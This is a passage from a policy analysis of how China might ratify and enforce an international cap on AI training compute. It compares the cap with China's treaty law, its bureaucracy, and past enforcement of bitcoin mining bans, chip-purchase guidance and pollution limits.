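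A president could still tell prosecutors to ignore violations. Congress could reduce the effect of such an order by letting companies that obeyed the cap sue competitors that didn't, since they would have a motive to sue and some of the knowledge needed.

Few members of Congress would vote for a law that kept American developers under a compute cap after China had abandoned its own, so Congress would probably make the law lapse when the agreement with China ended. If Congress drafted that provision carelessly, a president could end the law just by giving Beijing notice of withdrawal. Congress could prevent this by having the law lapse only after it voted to end the law or inspectors found that China had broken the cap.

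## How a compute cap would be carried out in China

China would need far fewer votes than the United States to bring the reference cap into force, and the Communist Party controls every body that would vote. The difficulty would come later, when ministries, provinces and companies had to carry out the Party's decision by registering chips and halting training runs.

### Negotiation and ratification

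Under the 1990 treaty-procedure law, the State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties. The foreign ministry, or another ministry working with it, drafts the Chinese text. The State Council must approve the draft, and approve it again if the talks change it substantially. After signature, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, decides whether to ratify. The committee's roughly 170 members act for the NPC between its annual sessions. The president then ratifies the treaty as the committee has decided. Cai, in *Chinese Foreign Relations Law* (2017), describes the president as "more of a rubber stamp" at this stage. Xi Jinping, the current president, gets his power mainly from his Party and military posts.

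Under the law, agreements that need ratification include political treaties, treaties on borders and extradition, any that conflict with Chinese law, and any whose parties agree to require it. The list does not name limits on AI training, so Beijing might class the cap as a lesser agreement that the State Council can approve alone. Cai notes that the State Council alone approved many tax and investment agreements that he thinks were important enough for the Standing Committee. American negotiators could prevent this by writing a ratification requirement into the cap. The Standing Committee would then have to publish the text in its bulletin. Formal withdrawal would also need the committee's approval, because the law applies the same procedure to leaving a treaty as to joining it.

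On paper, that exit rule is stricter than the American one, since a US president can probably give notice without anyone else's consent. In practice, the same Party leaders control every consent. Regulations in force since January 2023 require officials to report treaties involving vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). The Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026 likewise places all lawmaking under the Party centre's leadership. The Party would therefore have approved a compute cap before the Standing Committee voted on it.

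The vote could come quickly because the committee meets about every two months. Xinhua's *Top legislature schedules standing committee session for late June* (2026) announced a session for 23–26 June, and NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) previewed the next one, for 25–28 August. If the two presidents signed a cap in March 2027, China could probably ratify it by the end of June. In the American example with the same signing date, the company in Virginia did not have to comply until January 2030.

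Negotiators would also have to specify whether the cap covers Hong Kong. The State Council can apply a treaty to Hong Kong and Macao if the treaty concerns diplomacy or defence, or if its terms require it to cover all of China, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)* (2022). If the cap were unclear about this, a mainland company might move a large run to a data centre in Hong Kong.

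### Rules that bind a company

Ratifying a treaty that caps computing power would not by itself make a training run over the cap illegal for a company in China. Chinese courts in principle do not apply treaties directly unless a specific law tells them to, according to *International Law in Chinese Courts* (2024), a chapter in a handbook edited by Ignacio de la Rasilla and Congyan Cai. The Supreme People's Court's rules on applying treaties, which took effect in January 2024, cover civil and commercial cases with a foreign element, such as a dispute over an international sale, according to Du and Yang's *Promulgation of the Interpretation of the Supreme People's Court on Several Issues* (2024).

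A compute cap concerns the state's power over companies. Human rights treaties also concern the state's power, and Chinese judges have mostly avoided ruling on them. China Justice Observer describes 49 cases in which a party relied on such a treaty, and the court avoided ruling on the treaty in 41 of them.

China would therefore need domestic rules as much as the United States would, but it could make them faster. The State Council can issue a regulation with fines and shutdown powers without asking the legislature, and ministries can add technical detail. Criminal penalties would need a statute. The Standing Committee usually considers a bill at three sessions, which would take at least four months. Companies could do little to delay any of this, because Chinese courts cannot strike down State Council regulations and do not accept lawsuits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs.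 A Chinese developer could not get a court order like the five-week one that could let a run in Virginia finish.

Article 30 of the NPC Standing Committee's *Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023) commits the state to fulfil its treaty obligations in good faith, and forbids treaties that contradict the Constitution. Mo (2025), in *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, notes that no earlier Chinese statute had explicitly ranked treaties below the Constitution. American courts also rank treaties below their constitution, so the restriction should not worry a negotiator much.

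Article 31 of China's Foreign Relations Law provides that carrying out a treaty must not undermine the country's sovereignty, national security or public interests. Arms control treaties often let a country leave when its supreme interests are at stake, but the country has to give notice, as the United States did before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Article 31 applies to treaties that China is still in, and it does not require the government to notify anyone. Breaking the treaty would still violate international law, because a state can't use its own laws as an excuse. But officials who quietly exempted a laboratory from the cap could argue that they were acting lawfully under Chinese law.

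### How an order reaches a data centre

A decision on the cap would come from Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's seven top leaders. Several of them, and several vice premiers, would then have to pass it on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a June briefing from an American institute that studies Asia, sets out who controls what:

- Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees economic planning and science. His portfolio formally includes the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning body that directs the national data-centre network.
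- Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees industry and state-owned companies, partly through the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).
- Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission above the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and AI services.
- Vice Premier He Lifeng runs trade talks with the United States and keeps some influence inside the NDRC through former colleagues.

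He Lifeng led the Chinese side of the September AI dialogue, but most of the agencies that would have to enforce a cap answer to other leaders. Provinces are another difficulty because they have the same official rank as ministries, so the MIIT cannot simply command a governor. It needs an order from the State Council or the Party, and governors have many other such orders to attend to.

Once an order has that backing, officials have several ways to make a data centre obey it.

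| Lever | Who holds it | Use for a compute cap | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project approval | NDRC, MIIT and local governments | Refuse sites that will not register their chips | Clusters already running |
| Electricity | Local governments and state grid companies | Find large loads and cut them off | Sites with their own power plants |
| State finance | Ministries, local governments and state banks | Make funding depend on compliance | Clusters that companies pay for themselves |
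| Licences | CAC | Keep a model trained above the ceiling off the public market | Models for internal or military use |
| Party discipline | Party inspectors and personnel departments | Dismiss or detain officials and state-company managers | Breaches that nobody reports |

The government already uses most of these tools for other purposes. Table.Media's *Data centers* (2025) reports that by July 2025 local governments had invested heavily in computing, China had at least 7,000 licensed data centres, and economic planners in Beijing wanted to slow the growth. An older report by TechCentral, a South African technology site, describes data centres in eastern China that struggled to expand because local governments limited their electricity.

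State funding may be the government's most far-reaching way to enforce a cap. Kaohoon International's *China Orders State-Funded Data Centers to Drop Foreign AI Chips*, which summarises a Reuters report, states that in late 2025 regulators told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Sites less than 30% complete were ordered to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. investingLive's *China stipulates that state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips* (2025) adds that most Chinese data centres had received some state money. If so, making a cap a condition of funding could cover most sites without a new law.

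Party discipline works most directly on state-owned companies. The Party appoints the heads of China's three big telecoms operators, and its investigators can hold officials for months without access to a lawyer. A telecoms manager fired over an unregistered cluster would probably not find another job in the state sector. The operators own some very large sites, and China Telecom is developing a 290-megawatt data centre in Shanghai, according to *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*, from Blackridge Research's market-research blog.

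Beijing can also monitor much of the country's computing capacity. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, put the national total for AI at 1.88 million petaFLOPS at the end of March. One petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the speed of one chip in the worked example, so the total equals 1.88 million such chips. More than 80% of this capacity is in eight hubs. A national platform for monitoring and dispatching computing work connects 1.37 million petaFLOPS, about 72% of the total. The rest equals about 510,000 chips, or five clusters of the size in the worked example. Outsiders cannot check these official figures. The platform is meant to direct work to spare capacity, and it would need more detailed reports to show that one job had occupied the same chips for a month.

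The register would also include companies that are not famous AI laboratories. Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, reported on 1 July that Meituan, a private company best known for food delivery, had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese chips. If each chip matched the rating in the worked example, the cluster would reach the ceiling in 66 days.

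Approvals, electricity limits and local officials cannot restrict the computing capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, because Chinese officials have no authority over a cluster in a country such as Malaysia. Beijing would have to regulate the firms that rent the capacity.

### Targets that local officials can miss

Selective implementation is the practice of carrying out some central orders and neglecting others. *Selective Policy Implementation in Rural China* (1999), by Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li, explains why rural officials enforced policies that villagers hated, such as birth limits and the collection of taxes and fees, while ignoring ones that villagers liked, such as village elections and limits on those same fees. An official's career depended on a contract full of targets, and superiors gave most weight to the ones they could count, such as births and revenue. The fairness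 of an election was much harder to measure, and villagers could not promote or dismiss officials, so an official could neglect elections without much risk.

China might enforce a compute cap well or poorly. Because the cap is a number, Beijing could make it one of the few targets that can end an official's career if missed. Local governments would then have a strong reason to enforce it, as they did with birth limits. But local officials could easily falsify the figures they report, and their superiors would need to know enough about AI to ask for the right ones.

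Local governments also have reasons to want more computing. Data centres bring investment and construction work, and they may also help officials' careers, though scholars disagree about how much economic growth counts in promotions to the highest posts. Gansu's government has promised that its cluster at Qingyang will exceed 150,000 petaFLOPS in 2026, up from a little over 100,000 at the end of 2025, according to China Daily's *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects, says provincial legislature* (2026). Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing, but projects in operation account for only 7.46% of that, or about 55 billion, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026).

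According to the same newsletter, the central government has repeatedly told local officials not to over-build low-quality data centres, and such plans may conflict with those orders. In July, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) reported unconfirmed rumours of new guidance limiting the types of data centre that local governments may build. If the rumours are true, the earlier warnings were not enough.

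The reference cap would be easier on governors than a limit on total computing, because a province could still meet its growth target with many smaller runs and by serving finished models to users. Local governments would be more likely to resist the register and the inspections. City officials who had attracted a flagship customer would not want inspectors to interrupt the customer's work, and those whose clusters contained smuggled chips would not want to list them. The inspectors would often depend on the city they were checking, because local branches of the NDRC and MIIT get their budgets and staff from the local government. A cap on the national total would create a more direct conflict, since each province would want the others to make the cuts.

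### Enforcement by campaign

When local neglect becomes a problem for the leadership, the usual remedy is campaign enforcement, an intense drive ordered from the top. The leadership makes one rule a priority for a few months. It sends inspection teams from outside the province, takes staff from several agencies and punishes a few officials in public. Local officials cooperate because, during the campaign, breaking the rule is worse for them than giving up some growth. Then the teams leave, the leadership turns to another problem and the local government goes back to neglecting the rule.

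China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has already issued a notice for a national drive to improve computing infrastructure. One aim is to reduce overcapacity at individual data centres, according to a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

A campaign would enforce the reference cap's registration of clusters much better than its limit on training runs. Inspectors who found an unregistered cluster would add it to the register, where it would stay after they left, but a training run could start and finish between campaigns. If Beijing ran a three-month campaign every two years, the 100,000-chip cluster could complete 19 forbidden runs one after another in the 21 months, or about 640 days, between campaigns. A developer could also wait for a campaign to end before starting a run. To catch runs as they happen,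 Beijing would need permanent inspectors who did not depend on the provinces for their pay.

### Expertise without authority

Even permanent inspectors would need the expertise to understand what they were inspecting. Asia Society argues that neither the Chinese nor the US government has a body that can both evaluate the most capable AI models and give binding orders about them, a problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap."

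The CAC's filing system is the main form of clearance for generative AI services, but the agency focuses mainly on online content and data. The NDRC has power over infrastructure but little knowledge of AI safety. Laboratories and research institutes hold much of the technical knowledge. Several of them joined the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 that does not test models itself, although some members do. The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks but lacks the rank and budget to direct the NDRC, the CAC or the army. Its diplomats could therefore accept terms that nobody on their delegation had the power to carry out.

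The United States is in much the same position. The government's largest group of experts on testing frontier models works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI cannot block a model's release, and companies take part in its testing voluntarily. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. More powerful agencies, such as the National Security Agency, concentrate on intelligence and cyber threats. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified review of the most capable models, but developers can decline to take part.

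The US Energy Department is a partial exception. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

Asia Society is mostly concerned with judging what models can do, which is harder than enforcing the reference cap. Officials enforcing a FLOP ceiling need to count chips and hours, not decide whether a model is dangerous, so the gap should do less damage to a compute cap than to an agreement about dangerous abilities. Recognising a single run that a developer had divided between two sites, or described as two projects, would still take engineers with the right to enter the sites. The NDRC starts with an advantage here because it already plans the national network and can order changes to it. No American agency has a comparable role over private data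 centres.

### The army's separate chain of command

State Council ministries such as the NDRC cannot give orders to China's armed forces, which answer to the Party through the Central Military Commission. Xi chairs the commission and is the only person at the top of both the civilian and military hierarchies. Article 13 of the Foreign Relations Law gives the commission its own role in military exchanges with other countries. If the State Council agreed to a cap and the MIIT enforced it, the cap would not cover the military's own computing clusters unless the commission issued a matching order.

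Military computing is also hard to separate from civilian computing. Asia Society describes units that the Central Military Commission set up in 2018 to look for useful commercial technology and connect it with military users. The units have been visibly active in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen, and appear to have kept working through recent purges of senior officers. A laboratory might train a model for the army on a company's chips, and the company could tell civilian inspectors that the work was secret. American inspectors would meet similar refusals at the Defense Department, but Congress funds that department and its committees can demand classified briefings. The NPC has no comparable record of supervising the Chinese army.

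### Why companies obey and what they hide

Private companies in China have fewer ways to refuse the state. Wang gives recent examples of the state punishing entrepreneurs who seem too independent. When Meta agreed to buy the Chinese AI company Manus, the authorities barred Manus executives from leaving the country during an investigation, then blocked the sale on national security grounds. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators and then, in Wang's account, disappeared from public view for five years. Other executives have disappeared into custody, and some have died there. Chinese founders have learned to leave major questions about AI to the state.

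Beijing has a means of enforcement that Washington lacks. If the leadership wanted a training run stopped, an official could call the company's founder and expect it to stop that day, with or without a regulation. The implied threat also extends to clusters that Chinese firms rent in other countries, as long as the founder or his family lives in China.

Fear of punishment makes companies obey, but it also gives them a reason to hide mistakes. Suppose a developer finds that one of its teams has accidentally exceeded the ceiling. Confessing would bring a penalty of 8, in units of whatever its founder cares about. Staying silent would bring a penalty of 30 if officials found out, but the chance of that is only one in five, so the expected penalty is 6 and the company stays silent. Doubling both punishments would not change its choice, because the expected penalty would be 16 for confessing and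 12 for silence. The government would get an honest report only if it treated confessions more leniently or found more of the breaches itself.

A city official who reports a hidden cluster may have to explain why he approved the site, and the superior who receives the report may have to explain why he appointed that official. If they hide the cluster instead, no newspaper, opposition party or independent campaign group is likely to expose them.

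Some direct evidence suggests that companies hold information back. Beijing created the National Data Administration in 2023, partly to open up the data that big technology firms keep to themselves. The agency's early attempts to list companies' data holdings reportedly met resistance, according to Asia Society. Data have commercial value that a chip register does not, so companies might be more open about chips they bought legally, but they would have less reason to be open about smuggled ones.

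### A reversal without an announcement

Suppose that in the fifth year of the cap the leadership decided that China needed one much larger model. It could instruct the NDRC to leave a site alone and a laboratory to start work, while the regulation remained in force for everyone else. Since this would not require withdrawing from the agreement, the leadership would not have to ask the Standing Committee for a vote.

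If China's leadership let a favoured company break the cap, few people in the country could do anything about it. A rival that had obeyed the cap could not expect a judge to enforce the treaty, and its founder would remember what happened to Jack Ma after he publicly criticised regulators. An editor who heard about the training run could not publish the story. Cai writes that the Chinese executive often exercises its power without meaningful checks and that its conduct of foreign relations is opaque to outsiders. He quotes Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms, as saying that the system's greatest advantage is that it carries out the leadership's decisions quickly, without interference from other quarters. That speed would also help the leadership if it decided to cheat.

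An American president could also try to cheat in secret, by using a classified laboratory or telling prosecutors to ignore a violation, but a competitor might sue, a congressional committee might ask questions, or an employee might talk to a reporter. A Chinese leader would mainly have to worry about foreign inspectors, foreign intelligence agencies and rivals inside the Party. North and Weingast argue that lenders trusted the English Crown more once Parliament could block a default, and nobody in Beijing has a comparable power to stop the leadership from breaking a commitment. Chinese law requires a formal withdrawal from a treaty to follow the same steps as joining, but leaders who meant to cheat in secret would have no reason to withdraw.

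## How Chinese orders on computing and pollution were obeyed

Beijing has never limited AI training, but it has ordered local governments and companies to shut down computers, stop buying certain chips and cut pollution that only instruments can detect. In several cases, outsiders could measure the results without relying on the officials who had to carry out the orders.

### The shutdown of bitcoin mining

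China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is the nearest thing to a national shutdown of computing. Bitcoin, the best-known cryptocurrency, depends on computers that compete to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle. The winner adds the next block of transactions to a public record and earns new bitcoins, which is why the work is called mining. Mining machines can't train AI models, and engineers measure their speed (the hashrate) in guesses per second, not FLOP. But a mining farm resembles a data centre in the ways that matter to an inspector, because both are buildings full of chips that use a lot of electricity.

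Some local governments had courted bitcoin miners with tax breaks and cheap power, often under the label of blockchain data centres. In April 2021 China hosted about 46% of the world's bitcoin mining. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that this share was already shrinking, so the ban can't explain all of the decline that followed.

The orders came in stages:

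- On 21 May a State Council committee on financial stability promised to crack down on bitcoin mining and trading.
- On 18 June two agencies in Sichuan, a province with abundant hydropower, ordered 26 suspected mining projects to close within two days. According to Arab News' *China cracks down on cryptocurrency mining* (2021), they also told state electricity companies to look for other miners and cut off their power at once. Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Yunnan ordered similar crackdowns.
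- On 3 September the NDRC, the national planning body, and ten other central bodies issued a notice covering the whole country. They published it three weeks later.

Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) reports that local governments in Sichuan had to carry out a "dragnet-style investigation", and that a former miner told the news agency AFP they had "closed everything". The inspections and power cuts were due by 25 June. But Caixin Global's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) reports that on the day of the order, the provincial energy bureau told reporters it was still checking whether the leaked documents were genuine.

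The provinces therefore acted more than two months before the central agencies issued their joint notice, which was an administrative document, not a law. The notice made provinces responsible for results, and cities and counties for the work. It barred power companies from supplying miners and banned public money for new projects. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) adds that superiors would consider the ban on new projects when they assessed how well a government saved energy. This gave local officials a career reason to carry out an instruction they might otherwise have neglected. Chinese courts later refused to uphold mining contracts, which left cheated investors without legal recourse.

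### How much mining stopped

Anyone can estimate the total speed of the world's bitcoin miners from the public record, without reports from governments or companies. The bitcoin software sets the difficulty of the puzzle so that miners should find about 144 blocks a day. If they find only 72, their combined speed has roughly halved.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the network's low point at 57.47 exahashes per second (EH/s) on 27 June 2021, 37 days after the committee's promise. An exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses. The network did not return to nearly its old speed, about 194 EH/s, until December. A single day's figure is noisy because luck affects how many blocks miners find, but the weekly average also fell by about half, so machines really did shut down on that scale.

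Finding out where the surviving machines were is much harder. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share the winnings. Cambridge asked several pools for the locations suggested by their members' internet addresses. By that measure, China's share was 34.3% in June, zero in July and August, and 22.3% in September, according to CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022).

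Neither the reported drop to zero nor the sudden recovery is believable. A miner can use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country, and Cambridge suspects that many Chinese miners did so during the crackdown. Its map shows Germany with 3.06% of world mining and Ireland with 1.97%, although Cambridge knows of no meaningful mining in either country. Once the danger had passed, Chinese miners apparently went back to local connections, which are faster and therefore slightly more profitable. Cambridge doubts that anyone could have found or built enough hidden sites in a single month to explain the recovery.

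Cambridge's figures give a rough range for the ban's effect in its first months. They imply about 41 EH/s in China in June, when some farms had already closed, and 30.5 EH/s in September. If every machine counted in September had run secretly all summer, the ban had removed only a quarter of the June total. If none had, miners had rebuilt three-quarters of that total almost immediately. In either case, a foreign government relying on internet addresses would have concluded in August that China had fully complied.

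By January 2022 China's share was 21.1%, slightly lower than in September. But the world total had grown, so that share amounted to nearly 40 EH/s, about as much as in June.

### The miners who stayed

Beijing continued its crackdown after the miners reappeared. *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reports that in November 2021 the NDRC announced it would concentrate on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned entities that mined. The same month, Peking University (2021) told its departments that higher authorities had reported mining on some of its computers. Malicious software had infected most of the machines, but officials outside the university had evidently noticed the mining before the university did.

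The authorities had planned for this kind of detection. In the People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, also from September 2021, they promised to combine online monitoring with on-site inspections and to improve the technology for tracking mining.

The method Shanghai used against cryptocurrency mining in 2022 would suit a compute cap well. Two municipal commissions told every data-centre operator to check its sites and customers for mining and return a stamped pledge by 25 June. The pledge and the company's record of keeping it would go into the city's public credit system, and operators who broke it would pay more for electricity. A pledge not to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP could use almost the same form. Operators would also need to check their sites and customers, because some miners had disguised their projects as cloud computing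 or data centres, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

More recent estimates come from Luxor, an American company that sells services to miners. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that Luxor combines data from mining pools with sales of mining machines and information on the software they run. The article describes Chinese mining as "underground and semi-tolerated".

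| Period | China's estimated share of world mining | Estimated speed in China (EH/s) | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 34.3% | 41 | Cambridge |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30.5 | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | Luxor |
| Early 2026 | 11.7% | 125 | Luxor |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 | Luxor |

China was still the world's third-largest mining country in mid-2026, after the United States and Russia. Its mining speed was nearly three times the June 2021 figure, but its power use has probably grown much less because newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity.

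The drop in early 2026 followed another round of enforcement. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, reports that about 400,000 machines went offline in Xinjiang in December 2025. Machines of a common older type make about 95 trillion guesses a second, so 400,000 of them would account for 38 EH/s, but Luxor's estimate for China fell by only 20 EH/s. The machines may have been weaker, other sites may have grown, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Luxor's Chinese figures are also suspiciously round. By the summer, Philpot was still attributing some of China's decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, though a low bitcoin price was driving miners out of business everywhere.

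Xinjiang covers about a sixth of China and has plenty of energy, which makes it a good place to hide Bitcoin mining. Industry sources told TheEnergyMag that dealers had been sending batches of mining machines there throughout 2025 (*Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China*, 2025), but the newsletter could not verify this or the online rumours of police raids.

The electricity used by China's miners suggests that a secret AI cluster may be hard to find by its power use. If the miners use 25 joules for every trillion guesses, a reasonable figure for fairly modern machines, 115 EH/s takes about 2.9 gigawatts, roughly as much as 40 clusters of the size in the worked example. The grid companies have either failed to notice this load or chosen not to investigate it.

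Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, gave a cryptocurrency mining company subsidies and cheap power. He had subordinates falsify figures to hide its electricity use, which reached about a tenth of the city's total. The mine ran for years before anyone exposed it. The Party expelled Xiao in November 2021, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power.

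### Why a training run is different from a mine

Mining machines work independently, so a miner can put fifty in a shed beside a small dam and another fifty somewhere else. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so they are kept in a few large buildings. A large secret training cluster should therefore be easier to find than the same amount of computing spread over a thousand sheds.

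Beijing, however, considered mining a waste of energy that contributed little to the economy. In the 2021 notice, the central agencies told officials to distinguish it from cloud computing and big data, which they wanted to encourage. Officials lost little by shutting a mine, but the reference cap would require them to stop work that the leadership has spent years telling them to support, at companies with far better connections than the average bitcoin miner.

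### Telling companies not to buy Nvidia chips

Beijing's guidance on Nvidia chips is a better test of how large technology companies respond when an order hurts them. In July 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weakened chip designed for China. Within weeks China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, and Bloomberg reported that officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told the biggest technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China.

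Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before an American licence requirement interrupted the trade. Sales fell to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, when licences were available again.

The H200, a much faster chip, had a similar reception. President Trump agreed to allow sales to China in December 2025. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had orders to keep it out, and later that Beijing had approved a first batch for some large companies. In May Tan called Beijing's response lukewarm and noted that the government required technology companies to use more Chinese chips. In November, according to The Straits Times, Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200. He was defending his government's chip policy, but Nvidia would have little reason to hide strong sales from its investors.

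Obedience is the most likely explanation for so few chip orders, but other causes probably contributed. The H20 was a poor chip for training, and American officials were demanding a share of the revenue. Some buyers may have waited, hoping Washington would permit a better chip. Beijing also gave much of this guidance privately, so a foreign government can see that Chinese companies have stopped buying a chip, but it can't read the instruction, learn who is exempt or find out when an official withdraws it.

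A stricter order in late 2025 required some state-funded data centres to remove foreign chips. This is a closer parallel to a cap than an instruction not to buy them, because removing hardware is expensive and easy to check. It is unclear how many sites complied.

### Chips from smugglers and chips in other countries

Companies that stopped buying Nvidia chips openly could still use them by buying smuggled ones or renting capacity abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that these two sources together make up about 52% of the computing power available to Chinese companies (see the first section).

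The chip smugglers were breaking American export law, not necessarily disobeying Beijing. Chinese officials had little reason to help enforce that law while they wanted the chips, but they showed more interest in stopping the smuggling once the chips competed with Huawei's. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that customs officers at major Chinese ports had begun strict checks for Nvidia chips. Beijing could presumably order similar checks under a compute cap, but smugglers have had years to learn how to hide chips, and the owners of several hundred thousand smuggled chips are used to keeping quiet about them.

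Renting computing power abroad is legal in both countries unless one of them restricts it. Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years.

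These deals are large enough to matter under the reference cap. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If Tencent's 15,000 chips worked as a single cluster, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 88 days. INF Tech would need about 19 months. To stop such a run by Tencent, a Chinese official would first have to learn about it from the company or from the Japanese side.

The mining ban had a similar effect. Many miners left for Kazakhstan, whose share of world mining reached 18.1% in August 2021. Beijing did not mind, because it only wanted the machines off its own grid. But under a compute cap, a training run in Johor, Malaysia, would count as much as one in Gansu.

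### Data centres that stand half empty

Beijing has had less success in persuading local governments to stop building data centres that few customers need. In 2021 the industry ministry set a target of raising the average utilisation of the country's data centres above 60% by the end of 2023. In July 2025 Reuters reported that many were running at only 20–30%. A few months earlier, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press estimates that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle.

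The ministry's target was for the share of server rack space in use, whereas the 20–30% described how busy the processors were. A data centre can fill every rack and still leave most of its processors idle. Studies of ordinary corporate servers in the United States in the 2010s found processors busy less than 20% of the time, so 25% is not proof of a glut. Cancelled projects and cheap rentals are better evidence that local governments had built too much.

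Central planners responded in 2025 with a nationwide review, scrutinised new projects more closely and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. Some of those would have failed without any order, because customers were losing interest and investors could see it.

The order was hard to follow partly because it conflicted with others. The central government also wanted a national computing network and more investment in the poorer western provinces, and a new data centre helped a local leader show progress on both. This was an unusual form of selective implementation, because officials who overbuilt could say they were following a central policy. The rumours of further limits in July 2026 suggest that the conflict continued.

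Idle capacity would make a compute cap harder to enforce, because someone planning a forbidden run could rent an idle site without building anything or turning away paying customers. The site's owner, perhaps an indebted city government, would welcome the money and be unlikely to ask questions. But the site's electricity use would jump and stay high for weeks, which an attentive grid company should notice.

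### Power plants that reported their own pollution

Studies of air pollution give the most precise evidence on Chinese compliance, because researchers could compare what officials and companies reported with an independent measurement. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond, 2018) makes this comparison for coal-fired power plants.

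In July 2014 stricter limits on sulphur dioxide took effect for existing plants. The new limit was 50 milligrams per cubic metre in "key regions", mostly around the big eastern cities, and 100 or 200 for most plants elsewhere. Instruments in the plants' chimneys sent readings to the government. Karplus and her colleagues compared those readings with NASA satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide in the air above the plants, which plant managers could not alter.

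The chimney instruments showed concentrations falling by about 14% when the limits took effect. Satellite data broadly matched these readings outside the key regions, but showed no matching fall inside them, where plants faced the toughest limit and reported large cuts. Satellites also pick up sulphur from nearby factories, so the mismatch doesn't prove that any particular plant cheated. But false reporting is a plausible explanation, since the gap appeared where compliance was most expensive.

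A compute cap would create the same temptation. Companies that never planned a run near 10²⁶ FLOP would lose nothing by complying, and their honest reports would make average compliance look excellent. The only reports that would matter much would come from the few companies that wanted to exceed the limit, and those companies would have the strongest reason to falsify their figures.

### Cities whose air got worse overnight

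Local governments also falsified pollution data, and a change in equipment revealed by how much. For years city officials collected and reported readings of PM10, dust fine enough to inhale. From 2012 the central government switched to automatic monitors that sent it the readings directly. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu, 2022) compared the readings just before and just after each station switched.

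Across 654 switches to automated monitoring, reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. New monitors don't make the air dirtier, and the weather doesn't depend on when they are installed, so the earlier reports were too low. Before automation, a city with a true reading of 135 would on average have reported 100. Poorer cities and more polluted ones understated their readings by more.

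A company that understated its computing by the same proportion would report a run of 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP as exactly at the reference ceiling. The equivalent of Beijing's monitors would be automatic counters on the chips that report directly to a national or international body, but a chip's owner has physical access to it all day.

The switch also helped clean the air. The University of Chicago estimates that fine-particle pollution in China fell by about 40% between 2013 and 2020, as Beijing gave cities firm targets and stopped relying on the cities' own measurements. Some officials then tampered with the monitors. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the inlets of air-sampling equipment. Beijing caught them only after it had started checking on the officials who did the monitoring, and a court later sent several of the Xi'an officials to prison.

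### The American version

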